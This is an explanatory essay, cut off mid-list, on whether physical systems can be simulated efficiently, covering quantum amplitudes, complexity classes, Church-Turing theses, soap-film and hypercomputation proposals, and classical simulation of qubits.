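# Can the physical world be simulated in detail? Computational complexity, quantum mechanics and the limits of prediction by simulation

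## What does it mean to simulate a physical system?

Simulating a physical system means computing how its state changes, or what a measurement on it would show, from its starting state and the laws it obeys. Astronomers do this for planets, engineers for bridges, and chemists for molecules. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, so a good enough computer might calculate the result of an experiment without anyone having to run it. The strongest version of this claim is that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would do its science this way.

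Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physics already had the laws behind "the whole of chemistry", in a passage reproduced in teaching material from the University of Rochester. The difficulty, he wrote, was that applying these laws exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He therefore called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

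*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) gives a modern argument for the same premise. It concerns the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths in which it applies. Once experiments have confirmed such a theory within that range, physicists can trust it to stay accurate there, and everyday life falls within the range. The argument covers only one level of description and does not provide a theory of psychology or economics. It also leaves open whether applying the laws to a protein or a living cell is computationally feasible.

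### Three tasks under one word

"Simulate" has at least three meanings. The most literal is to follow a system through time. The programmer supplies the laws, a starting state and a duration, and the computer returns the final state or, more usefully, the value of some quantity that an experimenter would measure. Georgescu, Ashhab and Nori (2013) state the general problem this way in *Quantum Simulation*. For example, a simulation might follow the motion of a molecule's electrons just after the molecule absorbs light.

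Often, though, chemists want a static property, which they can calculate without following the system through time. To find out whether two molecules will bind, they compare energies, especially that of the ground state, the state of lowest energy. Calculating static properties and simulating dynamics, or change over time, can differ considerably in difficulty. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, an essay arguing for quantum computers (machines that compute with quantum states), Spiropulu and Neven (2026) accept that classical methods sometimes approximate ground-state properties well, but argue that these methods alone are insufficient for dynamics. They are advocates, but Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, also singles out dynamics as something classical computers are especially bad at. Static properties can be difficult too, and Preskill describes systems whose ground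 state looks hard to find even with a quantum computer.

Predicting the behavior of one particular real object, such as this cell, this battery or the weather over Lisbon on Friday, requires both a correct program and a measurement of the object's actual starting state. Even a complete description of that state may not determine what happens next. Preskill's example is a radioactive nucleus about to emit an alpha particle. The fullest description that the laws of physics allow gives only a probability that the nucleus will decay within the next second, so even a flawless simulation could not predict when it will decay.

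### Classical states and quantum states

The state of a physical system is the list of numbers that the laws of physics use to determine what happens next. The state of a classical particle consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, so the state of n particles takes about 6n numbers.

Recording one position exactly, as a real number with endless decimals, would take infinitely many bits. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that finite precision should be enough, because quantum mechanics and quantum gravity suggest that the continuity of measurable quantities is an artifact of the theory. He does not think the size of quantum states can be dismissed as easily, because nobody knows where quantum mechanics could break down without contradicting current experiments.

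The simplest quantum system is the qubit, which is anything with two perfectly distinguishable states, labeled 0 and 1, such as an electron whose spin points up or down. A qubit can also be in a superposition of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the complex numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², so |a|² and |b|² must add up to 1.

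A qubit differs from a coin toss because its amplitudes can be negative and can therefore cancel. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation on one qubit, turns |0⟩ into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for each outcome, and turns |1⟩ into the same superposition with a minus sign on the second amplitude. Applying the gate once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. Tossing a fair coin a second time leaves the result just as random, but applying the gate a second time before measuring creates two routes to the outcome 1, with amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2. These sum to zero, so the measurement always gives 0.

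A system of several qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of zeros and ones. Three qubits have eight, for the strings 000 to 111, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. *Quantum simulation* (2018) compares N classical spins, which take N binary numbers to describe, with N quantum spins, which take 2ᴺ complex coefficients.

A program can sometimes simulate a system without storing the full list. A table of probabilities for n coins also has 2ⁿ entries, but a program can instead toss n simulated coins, record the result and average over many runs. This method does not work for quantum systems in general, because different routes to the same outcome can cancel. Whether an outcome ever occurs depends on all the routes to it together, and a program that follows one route at a time misses the cancellation.

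The memory needed to store every amplitude grows quickly with the number of particles. Georgescu and colleagues estimate that the spin state of 40 particles takes about 4 terabytes. They count four bytes per amplitude, but storing both the real and imaginary parts at that precision takes twice as much. For 80 particles their figure is 5 × 10¹² terabytes, roughly ten thousand times all the information that humankind stored in 2007. Preskill notes that 300 qubits have about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, too many to write down even using every atom in the visible universe. *Toward quantum simulations of biological information flow* (2012) reports that memory large enough for many millions of classical particles can hold the state of at most 31 qubits. Arithmetic confirms this, since 31 qubits at eight bytes per amplitude fill about 17 gigabytes, enough to store the positions and velocities of some 700 million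 classical particles at four bytes per number.

Measuring n qubits yields one string of n bits, not the full description of their state. Alexander Holevo proved that no procedure can extract more than n bits of classical information from a single copy of the state.

### Entanglement, the Hamiltonian and the Schrödinger equation

Some quantum states can be described with few numbers. If each of n qubits has its own state, two real numbers describe each qubit and 2n describe them all. Other states need more numbers because of entanglement, a correlation between quantum parts that prevents us from describing each part's state separately. In the standard example, two qubits have amplitude 1/√2 for 00, amplitude 1/√2 for 11 and zero amplitude for 01 and 10. The pair has a definite state, although neither qubit has one of its own. Each qubit measured alone gives a random result, but the two results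 always agree.

People in different cities cannot make such a state by telephoning each other and preparing their own qubits. The qubits have to interact, or someone has to send one of them across. In ordinary matter particles interact all the time, in a manner that the Hamiltonian specifies. The Hamiltonian, written H, is the mathematical object that gives a quantum system's energies and fixes how its state changes. The rule for the change is the Schrödinger equation:

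iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩

Here |ψ⟩ is the full list of amplitudes, t is time, ħ is a constant of nature and i is the square root of −1. In words, the Hamiltonian H acting on the present state gives the rate at which the state is changing. The Hamiltonian also determines the ground state, which is the state with the lowest energy.

Written out in full, H is a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, but it has a much shorter description. Because interactions are mostly local, H is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring particles, and the number of terms grows only in proportion to n. The state still takes a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes to describe. A classical program can always apply the law by brute force, storing the whole list and updating it in small time steps. Preskill points out that, with a random number generator for the final measurement, an ordinary computer can in this way compute anything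 that a quantum computer can. The two differ in how much time and memory they need.

Entanglement tends to build up as this process runs. In systems out of equilibrium, according to *Quantum simulation*, it is likely to grow without limit, and classical computers soon can't keep up. However, the number of amplitudes shows only how much computation brute force needs, not that every method needs as much. Preskill calls the vast space of quantum states "to some degree illusory". Reaching a typical state of n qubits through interactions between pairs would take a number of steps exponential in n, so both natural processes and future engineers can reach only a small part of the space. The states in that part can sometimes be described more briefly than by listing every amplitude.

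### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computer scientists judge a method by how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the problem, n. The number is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it is multiplied by a constant factor each time n goes up by one, as 2ⁿ doubles. The times below assume a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

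| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would reduce the last entry to 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. With the exponential method, it could simulate about ten more particles in the same time.

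Theorists call polynomial-time methods efficient, or tractable. Aaronson says this definition is convenient because the boundary between polynomial and exponential hardly ever depends on details such as how the machine's memory works, and because a polynomial method that calls another as a subroutine remains polynomial. He acknowledges the obvious objection that 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, but replies that "polynomial" has matched "efficient in practice" so often that theorists became comfortable equating the two. In the 1981 talk that Preskill's article commemorates, the physicist Richard Feynman set a stricter requirement, that the number of computer elements grow only in proportion to the system's volume in space and time.

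The objection has some force for physics. *The cost of simulating classically tractable quantum circuits and dynamics* (2026) reports that even quantum processes that classical computers can simulate in polynomial time can require too much computation in practice. For example, Pauli propagation, a method that tracks the quantity to be measured instead of the whole state, can exhaust a terabyte of memory within a few hours. A simulation can often be given more time, but it cannot run if it does not fit in memory. We therefore learn little from a proof of polynomial growth about the time and memory needed to simulate a given molecule. Even if we knew both the growth rate and the resources required, we would still not know what we must measure before the simulation can start.

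### Classes of problems

Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, sorts yes-or-no problems into classes. Questions about physics can be reworded to fit this format. For example, "What is the ground-state energy?" becomes "Is the ground-state energy below this value?" Twenty such questions, each halving the remaining interval, narrow the energy to about one millionth of the original range. Five classes matter for simulation, and *Quantum Computational Complexity* (Watrous, 2008) gives their standard definitions.

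- P contains the problems that a classical computer solves in polynomial time without random choices.
- BPP contains those that a classical computer solves in polynomial time with random choices, giving the right answer with probability at least 2/3.
- BQP contains those that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, again with probability at least 2/3 of being right.
- NP contains those whose yes answers a classical computer can check in polynomial time when someone supplies a proof, as with a completed Sudoku grid.
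- QMA contains those whose yes answers a quantum computer can check in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, when the proof it receives is a quantum state.

The 2/3 threshold is a convention, because running the program repeatedly and taking a majority vote can make the chance of error as small as desired. Simulating how a quantum system changes over time leads naturally to the class BQP, and finding its ground state leads to QMA. Quantum computers are conjectured, but not proven, to solve some problems in polynomial time that classical computers cannot.

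### Fine-grained and coarse-grained simulation

The computing resources a simulation needs depend on how much detail it keeps. A fine-grained simulation tracks individual atoms or electrons. A coarse-grained one tracks averages or groups of particles and leaves out the finer detail.

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so even a classical fine-grained state, with six numbers per molecule, requires 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. A weather model instead divides the atmosphere into boxes, many of them kilometres wide, and stores a few averages for each, such as pressure, temperature, humidity and wind. This works because the averages closely follow equations that don't involve individual molecules. Averaging is often less suitable in chemistry. Whether a drug binds to its target can depend on the positions of a few atoms, and averaging over those atoms removes the information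 needed to predict whether it will bind.

"Fine-grained" is relative. A chemist who follows every electron in a molecule usually treats each atomic nucleus as a single charged point and ignores the quarks inside it. In quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics, any volume of space formally holds infinitely many variables, which no finite machine could store. Physicists keep a finite number of them and expect a good approximation, because a process with limited energy cannot probe arbitrarily short distances.

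Large objects allow a further simplification. Their surroundings constantly interact with them and in effect keep measuring them, a process physicists call decoherence, and classical physics describes a continually measured system well. An engineer can therefore simulate a steel bridge without tracking quantum amplitudes. But the engineer needs to know the steel's strength, which depends on how its electrons bind the atoms together, and that is a quantum problem.

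## Can every physical process be simulated with only a polynomial slowdown?

A short argument, which needs very little physics, leads to the conclusion that a computer can simulate any physical process at polynomial cost:

1. Physics is local. No influence travels faster than light, so over a short enough time, what happens in one place depends only on its immediate surroundings.
2. A bounded region with limited energy has a limited number of distinguishable states, so a finite number of bits can describe it.
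3. Divide the system into N small cells. A fixed rule then gives each cell's next state from its own present state and the states of its neighbours.
4. Following the system for T time steps takes about N × T updates.
5. A universal computer can carry out these updates, and one universal computer can imitate another with only polynomial overhead.

The simulation's running time therefore grows at most as a fixed power of the size and duration of the process, which theorists call a polynomial slowdown. The argument is good for a classical world, but it fails in a quantum world because of entanglement.

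The physicist Jacob Bekenstein imagined slowly lowering a system into a black hole, and used the second law of thermodynamics to derive a limit on the system's number of distinguishable states. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* gives the limit as S ≤ 2πER, where S is the entropy (the number of bits times ln 2), E is the energy, and R is the radius of the smallest sphere around the system, all in the natural units of quantum gravity. For a one-kilogram object in a sphere of ten centimetres' radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. No computer could store that much, but the argument depends only on the number being finite. *The Dirac Quantum Automaton* (2012) quotes Feynman, who reportedly liked the idea of such a limit, asking, "How could there possibly be an infinite amount of information in any finite volume?"

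The universal computer can be very simple. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. *The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) cites the standard result that a machine with one tape can imitate a machine with several tapes in roughly the square of the number of steps. A billion steps might become 10¹⁸, so at a billion steps per second, a one-second computation would take 32 years. Theorists accept this slowdown because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) points out that Turing machines and cellular automata, grids of cells that all update at once from their neighbours, can also simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown.

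### What a finer grid costs

Suppose an engineer wants to simulate sound waves for one second in a cube of air one metre on each side. Dividing the cube into cells one centimetre wide gives a million cells. The time step should be no longer than sound takes to cross one cell, about 29 microseconds, so simulating one second takes about 34,000 steps, or about 34 billion cell updates.

Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells along each of the three dimensions, which makes eight times as many cells. Sound crosses each cell in half the time, so the simulation also needs twice as many time steps. The work grows by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16, to about 540 billion updates.

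After ten halvings, the cells are a hundredth of a millimetre wide and the work has grown by a factor of about a trillion. A machine that performs a billion updates per second would finish the coarsest version in 34 seconds and the finest in 1.2 million years. The work grows polynomially with the number of cells along one edge, as its fourth power, but exponentially with the number of halvings. A claim of polynomial growth therefore means little until the size of the problem is defined. In the argument above, it is the number of cells and time steps.

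### From the Church-Turing thesis to a claim about physics

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by following rules. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that the original thesis of Turing and the logician Alonzo Church was that a Turing machine can compute anything an idealised human computer can. The thesis was not about the laws of physics or the speed of computation.

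Robin Gandy extended the idea to machines in 1980. He assumed that a machine's parts have a minimum size and that signals between them travel no faster than light, so only a limited number of parts can affect any one part within a given time. He stated these assumptions precisely as four principles and proved that a Turing machine can compute anything computed by a machine that satisfies them, even one that updates an unlimited number of parts at once. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), it is hard to imagine building a device that breaks these principles. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (2018), think his analysis is less general. Gandy excluded analogue machines, and his principles do not directly apply to machines that make random choices.

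David Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing, turned the thesis into a claim about nature. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed that a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves in each step, that motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be written down in finite form. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the outputs could statistically distinguish it from the original.

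Classical physics does not meet this standard. A Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs, so it can only approximate a particle whose position can be any real number. Deutsch argued that a quantum computer can perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space, but he left open whether all finite systems in nature are like this. He regarded the principle as an empirical claim, comparable to the third law of thermodynamics. The laws of physics, rather than logic alone, determine whether a device can compute functions that a Turing machine cannot, and even whether a calculator can add.

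Simulating every step of a process is also different from answering every question about it. A computer can run any program step by step, but Turing's work implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Copeland and Shagrir therefore distinguish the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system from the stronger claim that it can calculate every aspect of the system's behaviour.

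None of these claims limits how long a computation may take. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right answer for every input, even if this takes longer than the age of the universe. It is efficiently computable if a program does so in polynomial time. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a classical computer with random choices can simulate any physically realizable computation with only a polynomial slowdown. *How Quantum Computers Fail* (2011) credits the first version to the physicist Stephen Wolfram in the 1980s. Aaronson cites strong evidence that P equals BPP, so the random choices may make little difference.

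A physical device could refute the extended thesis. If some piece of matter reliably did in a minute what classical computers needed exponential time to simulate, anyone who could set its starting state and read the result could use it as a faster computer. Several people have proposed such devices.

### Soap films and folding proteins

A Steiner tree is the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, where the lines may also meet at extra points. Finding one is NP-hard, meaning a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. According to computer-science folklore, dipping two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water produces a Steiner tree in seconds, because the soap film settles into the shape with the lowest energy.

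Bringsjord and Taylor used this to argue that P equals NP. They reasoned that soap films find Steiner trees in polynomial time and that, by the extended thesis, a Turing machine can simulate classical objects like soap films with only a polynomial slowdown, so a Turing machine can find Steiner trees in polynomial time too. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, so they would have to reject the extended thesis if soap films really did find Steiner trees in polynomial time.

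Aaronson tested the claim about soap on problems with three to seven pegs. He used two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, copper rods for pegs and a tub of soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the best network, but it was less reliable with more. Dipping the same arrangement twice could produce different networks, and some did not connect all the pegs. Even with four or five pegs, a film sometimes took about ten seconds to relax into a better shape.

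The film gets stuck in a local minimum, a shape that no small change can improve, even though a better one exists. A rock can likewise rest in a mountain crevice even though the valley floor is lower. Seven pegs are too few to measure how the time grows with the number of pegs, but classical physics gives no reason to expect the film to find the best network. The film is not a counterexample to the extended thesis, because an accurate simulation only has to reach the same local minimum as the film, not solve the Steiner tree problem.

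People have made similar claims for protein folding and for spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Proteins fold quickly, but Aaronson thinks this is probably because evolution favoured proteins without local minima. If an engineer designed a protein whose lowest-energy state encoded the answer to a hard problem, we would have no particular reason to expect it to fold as quickly or reliably. Computing a system's lowest-energy state can therefore be much harder than simulating what the system does.

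### Machines that need infinite precision

Other proposals depend on quantities that are exact to infinitely many decimal places. In 1979 Schönhage showed that a machine could solve NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, in polynomial time if it could add, subtract, multiply, divide and round down real numbers of unlimited precision, with each operation taking a single step. It would pack exponentially many bits into one number and operate on all of them at once. Aaronson objects that a region can hold at most about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface area. As the problems got larger, storing a number with exponentially many bits would eventually require an exponentially large machine.

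The scatter machine, which Beggs and Tucker analysed, is a clearer example of the use of precision. A computer sets the height of a cannon, which fires a particle at a sharp wedge. The particle bounces up if the cannon is above the tip of the wedge and down if it is below. The computer aims each shot at the middle of the range where the tip could still be, so each shot reveals one more binary digit of the tip's position.

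If that position can be any real number, its digits can encode answers that no program could compute. Gorard cites a theorem that a polynomial-time computer with such a wedge can solve the problems in the class P/poly. A classical computer can solve these in polynomial time if it is given a suitable string of bits for each input length. They include problems that no Turing machine can solve without such strings.

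Nobody could build this wedge. If the first range is one metre, then after 33 shots the remaining range is about as wide as an atom, and no wedge made of atoms is sharp at that scale. After 116 shots the range is smaller than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which most physicists think distance has no meaning. The machine also relies on Newtonian mechanics, which, as *Practical intractability* (2012) notes, fails at very small scales. But the polynomial-slowdown argument depends heavily on a bounded region having only finitely many distinguishable states, because without that limit a wedge and a cannon would be a counterexample.

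Machines of unlimited speed have similar problems. A computer might take one second for its first step, half a second for the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. According to Aaronson, the time per step would shrink to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, in fewer than 150 steps. A traveller could instead leave an ordinary computer running on Earth, fly off at nearly the speed of light and return after the computer had worked for centuries. But gaining an exponential amount of computing time this way would require an exponential amount of fuel.

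Copeland and Shagrir describe a more elaborate scheme by Németi and colleagues, in which the traveller enters a rotating black hole and, within a finite time, can receive a signal sent by the computer on Earth at any point in its endless future. The scheme's designers say it does not conflict with any accepted principle of physics. Aaronson thinks our current understanding of the Planck scale rules out all proposals of this kind.

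In 1981 Pour-El and Richards found that, under the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions, some starting conditions that a computer can calculate lead to later behaviour that no computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

A device that works only when everything about it is exact would be useless as a computer, since real devices have noise. *Computing over the Reals* therefore asks whether any robust physical system is hard to simulate numerically. A proof that every hard-to-simulate system is highly unstable would rule this out. A quantum computer is the best candidate for a system that is both robust and hard to simulate.

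### Where quantum mechanics breaks the argument

In quantum physics, interactions are also between neighbours, and a bounded region still seems to have only finitely many distinguishable states. But the argument assumes that each cell has its own state, and entangled cells do not. With 100 two-state cells, a classical time step takes 100 updates. In a brute-force quantum simulation, updating one cell can change all 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, so a time step takes about 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³², updates.

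Brute force is not the only classical method, so the conclusion could still be true even though the argument fails. The main reason to doubt the conclusion is that quantum computers can do some things fast that nobody knows how to do fast classically. The standard example is Peter Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of a number in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Copeland and Shagrir call it a potential counterexample to the extended thesis, but a controversial one, because some computer scientists doubt that the quantum computer it needs is physically reasonable. *Simulating quantum field theory with a quantum computer* (2018) calls the classical thesis "probably wrong". In his slides *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Aaronson counts himself among the many who now believe it is false.

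Quantum computation is much less of a threat to computability, since brute-force simulation still works in principle. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, write that it "shatters complexity theory, but is innocuous to computability theory". Others had shown that quantum theory as it stands could in principle violate the physical Church-Turing thesis. Arrighi and Dowek proved a quantum version of Gandy's theorem, which gives conditions under which the thesis holds, including limits on the density and speed of information.

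The usual fix is to run the simulation on a quantum computer. A few qubits represent each cell, and because interactions are local, each update acts on only a few qubits, so the number of operations is again polynomial in N and T. The revised claim, the quantum Church-Turing thesis, is that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any process that occurs in nature. Quanta Magazine's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* describes it as a change to Deutsch's principle, which now requires the simulation to be efficient but allows it to be approximate, as long as the error can be made as small as desired.

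When that article appeared, nobody had derived the repaired principle from the laws of physics. One reason is that physicists do not yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so it is unclear whether a quantum computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. *On Quantum Simulation Of Cosmic Inflation* (2020) finds another possible problem in the rapid expansion of the early universe. With one standard simulation method, the computation required grows roughly exponentially with the number of times the universe expands by a factor of e, about 2.7. The paper takes this as a sign that the thesis fails if the expansion goes on long enough. However, this does not rule out a more efficient method, and the universe's volume also grows exponentially with the same number. Aaronson's slides list no known counterexamples to the quantum thesis. There is little reason to doubt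 it for molecules, materials and cells, where quantum gravity plays no role.

### What a polynomial slowdown does not promise

In the sound example, fourth-power growth turned seconds into a million years, but a simulation can be impractical even with a smaller exponent. A classical simulation of a litre of air might update each of its 2.5 × 10²² molecules every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), a typical time step for simulating molecules. The number of updates is proportional to the number of molecules and the duration, which is about the best growth one could hope for. Simulating one second still takes 2.5 × 10³⁷ updates, which would keep a machine performing 10¹⁸ updates per second busy for about 800 billion years.

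Complexity theory ignores constant factors. Aaronson points out that one processor can do anything 10²⁰ parallel processors can do if it runs 10²⁰ times as long, so the extra processors do not change which problems count as efficiently solvable. In practice, though, a factor of 10²⁰ can determine whether an answer arrives within a year. The thesis also permits a slowdown, so a simulation may finish after the process it simulates.

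### Computational irreducibility

Some processes can be predicted without simulating every step. For example, if a planet moves in a perfect circle at constant speed, an astronomer can directly calculate where it will be after a million orbits. Wolfram conjectures that many natural systems have no such shortcut, so predicting them takes at least as many computational steps as the systems themselves take. He calls this computational irreducibility. Wolfram Science contrasts irreducible systems with those whose behaviour is repetitive or nested.

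Wolfram's conjecture arose from cellular automata such as rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, rule 30 produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Nobody knows a much faster way to find the middle cell's colour after a given number of steps than running the automaton. But nobody has proved that there is no such shortcut, either for rule 30 or for any specific natural system.

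With his slowdown theorem, Gorard tries to prove something more general. He calls a computation reducible if another Turing machine of the same type can get the same result in fewer steps. Suppose every physical system containing a computer were reducible, so that a faster program always existed to predict its final state. Then one could build a system whose computer runs the program that predicts that same system, waits for the prediction and does something else. This would contradict the assumption that the prediction is correct, so at least one such system must be irreducible.

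The theorem shows only that some irreducible system exists, and the proof uses a system designed to make its own predictor fail. A protein or a storm might still have a shortcut. The proof also assumes that the system is discrete and deterministic, and Gorard says that it does not apply to quantum systems with random measurement results. He also argues that the outcome of a classical experiment can be undecidable because the computation can be made arbitrarily long. This does not follow, because a computation can take arbitrarily long and still finish, and his theorem about the scatter machine assumes that a Turing machine can compute the result.

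A computer that simulates the whole universe, itself included, is at least mathematically possible. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves this for any universe whose changes a Turing machine can reproduce and in which one can build any Turing machine. He does not assume that our universe meets these conditions.

Irreducibility limits how far the number of steps can be reduced, but a computer may take each step much faster than the system does. Astronomers can calculate years of planetary motion in seconds even when they follow the planets step by step. Coarse-grained predictions can also take far less computation than detailed ones. Even if there is no shortcut for calculating the paths of the molecules in a litre of air, the ideal gas law gives the air's pressure in one line of arithmetic.

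## Is quantum physics hard for classical computers?

Feynman (1982), in *Simulating Physics with Computers*, made the classic argument that quantum physics is hard for classical computers. He began with ordinary probability. If each of R particles can be at any of N points, a full table of probabilities has an entry for each of the Nᴿ possible arrangements. Ten particles and a hundred points give 10²⁰ entries. Feynman had ruled out any computer that must grow exponentially with the system it simulates, and this excluded such a table.

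Random choices solve this problem for classical particles, as they do for coin tosses. Feynman tried to do the same for quantum mechanics. He rewrote its equations as rules for a machine that makes random choices, but some of the "probabilities" came out negative.

His example is a single spin, described by four numbers: 0.6 for ++, −0.1 for +−, 0.3 for −+ and 0.2 for −−. The first sign gives the result of measuring the spin along one axis, the second gives the result along another, and whether the two signs match gives the result along the third. The chance that the first sign is plus is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the chance that the second is plus is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the chance of a match is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. These probabilities are all between 0 and 1, and no experiment seems able to measure any of the four numbers by itself. But a computer can't simulate the spin by choosing one of the four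 combinations at random, because it would have to choose +− with a probability of −0.1.

He then argued that a cleverer set of rules would not remove the problem. An atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each passes through a crystal that sends it one of two ways. If the crystals are at the same angle, the two photons always give the same result. If the angles differ by 30 degrees, quantum mechanics predicts that the results agree three quarters of the time, and experiments confirm this. Suppose instead that each photon carries a fixed result for every angle. The results at 0 and 90 degrees must be opposite, so the result must change on at least one of the three 30-degree steps between them. The photons can then agree at most two thirds of the time, which is less than the three quarters observed.

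Feynman concluded that a local classical computer cannot imitate quantum mechanics. The restriction to local computers matters because the photon argument rules out a machine with two separated parts that produce their results without communicating. A single computer that keeps track of both photons can easily get the right statistics by choosing the first result at random and making the second agree with it three quarters of the time. The photon argument therefore does not show how long a simulation takes. The argument that simulation requires exponential resources depends on the size of the table.

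As a solution, he suggested building the computer from quantum parts. He believed such a machine could imitate any quantum system, though he was not sure his proposed design could handle fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons.

### The memory needed for 50 qubits

A standard program stores each amplitude in 16 bytes, so n qubits take 16 × 2ⁿ bytes. For 50 qubits this is about 18 petabytes, or 18 million gigabytes. In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) reported the first full simulation of this size. The part of the JUPITER supercomputer available to them had one eighth of the memory they needed, so they stored each amplitude in two bytes, which reduced precision somewhat. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) compares simulation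 programs and describes theirs as the only one of them that has gone beyond 42 qubits.

Each additional qubit doubles the memory required. At 60 qubits the same program would need the memory of a thousand JUPITERs, and at 300 qubits no conceivable machine could run it. These limits apply to programs that store every amplitude, which a simulator doesn't have to do.

### Adding up paths

A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, each acting on one or two qubits. To find the probability of a particular result, a program can add up the amplitudes of all the routes that lead to it, keeping only one route in memory at a time.

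Take a circuit with one qubit, which starts as 0, and two gates. The first is the Hadamard gate, which here gives each outcome an amplitude of 1/√2, or about 0.707. The second gate, G, turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, and turns 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 0.8 for 0 and −0.6 for 1. Two paths lead to a final result of 1:

| Path | Amplitude | Running total |
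|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 0.707 × 0.8 = 0.566 | 0.566 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | 0.707 × (−0.6) = −0.424 | 0.141 |

The probability of a 1 is the square of the total, or 0.02. If the gates had been coin tosses with the same individual probabilities, the probability would have been 0.5. To compute this cancellation correctly, the program needs to store only the current path and the running total, not the full state.

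Adding up the paths through a circuit of n qubits and m gates takes memory that grows only in proportion to n and m, but the time grows exponentially, because if every gate offers two branches, there are 2ᵐ paths. In *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite*, Aaronson considers a circuit of 50 qubits and 1,000 gates. Storing its state takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ numbers, which a large company might manage, but adding up its paths takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, steps, which will never be feasible.

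He and Lijie Chen found a method between these two. Suppose the gates are arranged in d layers. To get the amplitude for going from one string of bits to another, their program considers every string the computer could be in halfway through. For each of these 2ⁿ strings, it computes the amplitudes of the first and second halves by cutting each half in two again. The method still needs little memory, and it takes roughly dⁿ steps. With 50 qubits and 40 layers, this is about 10⁸⁰ steps instead of 10³⁰¹. Extra memory makes the method faster.

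A group mostly at IBM used this idea, among others, to compute all the output amplitudes of a 49-qubit circuit with 4.5 terabytes of memory. Storing the state at 16 bytes per amplitude would have taken about 9,000 terabytes. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Ryan Babbush of Google pointed out that the resources the IBM method needs grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the method suits short circuits.

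Programs that exploit the structure of a particular calculation can do better still. De Raedt and colleagues report that the largest number they factored with their general simulator, using the original form of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm, was 65,531, which took 48 simulated qubits. A program written specially for that algorithm factored 549,755,813,701.

All the general methods above take exponential time, although adding up paths needs only polynomial memory. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time classical method is impossible.

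### Why there is no proof

Bernstein and Vazirani (1997), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, showed that one quantum machine can efficiently imitate any other of the type Deutsch had described. They also defined BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers solve in polynomial time. BQP has a place in a chain of classes, each of which lies inside the next:

P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP

The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. It leaves open whether the two classes are equal.

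- P lies inside BPP because a program that may make random choices can simply not make any.
- BPP lies inside BQP because a quantum computer can run ordinary programs, and can produce random bits by measuring a qubit in an equal superposition.
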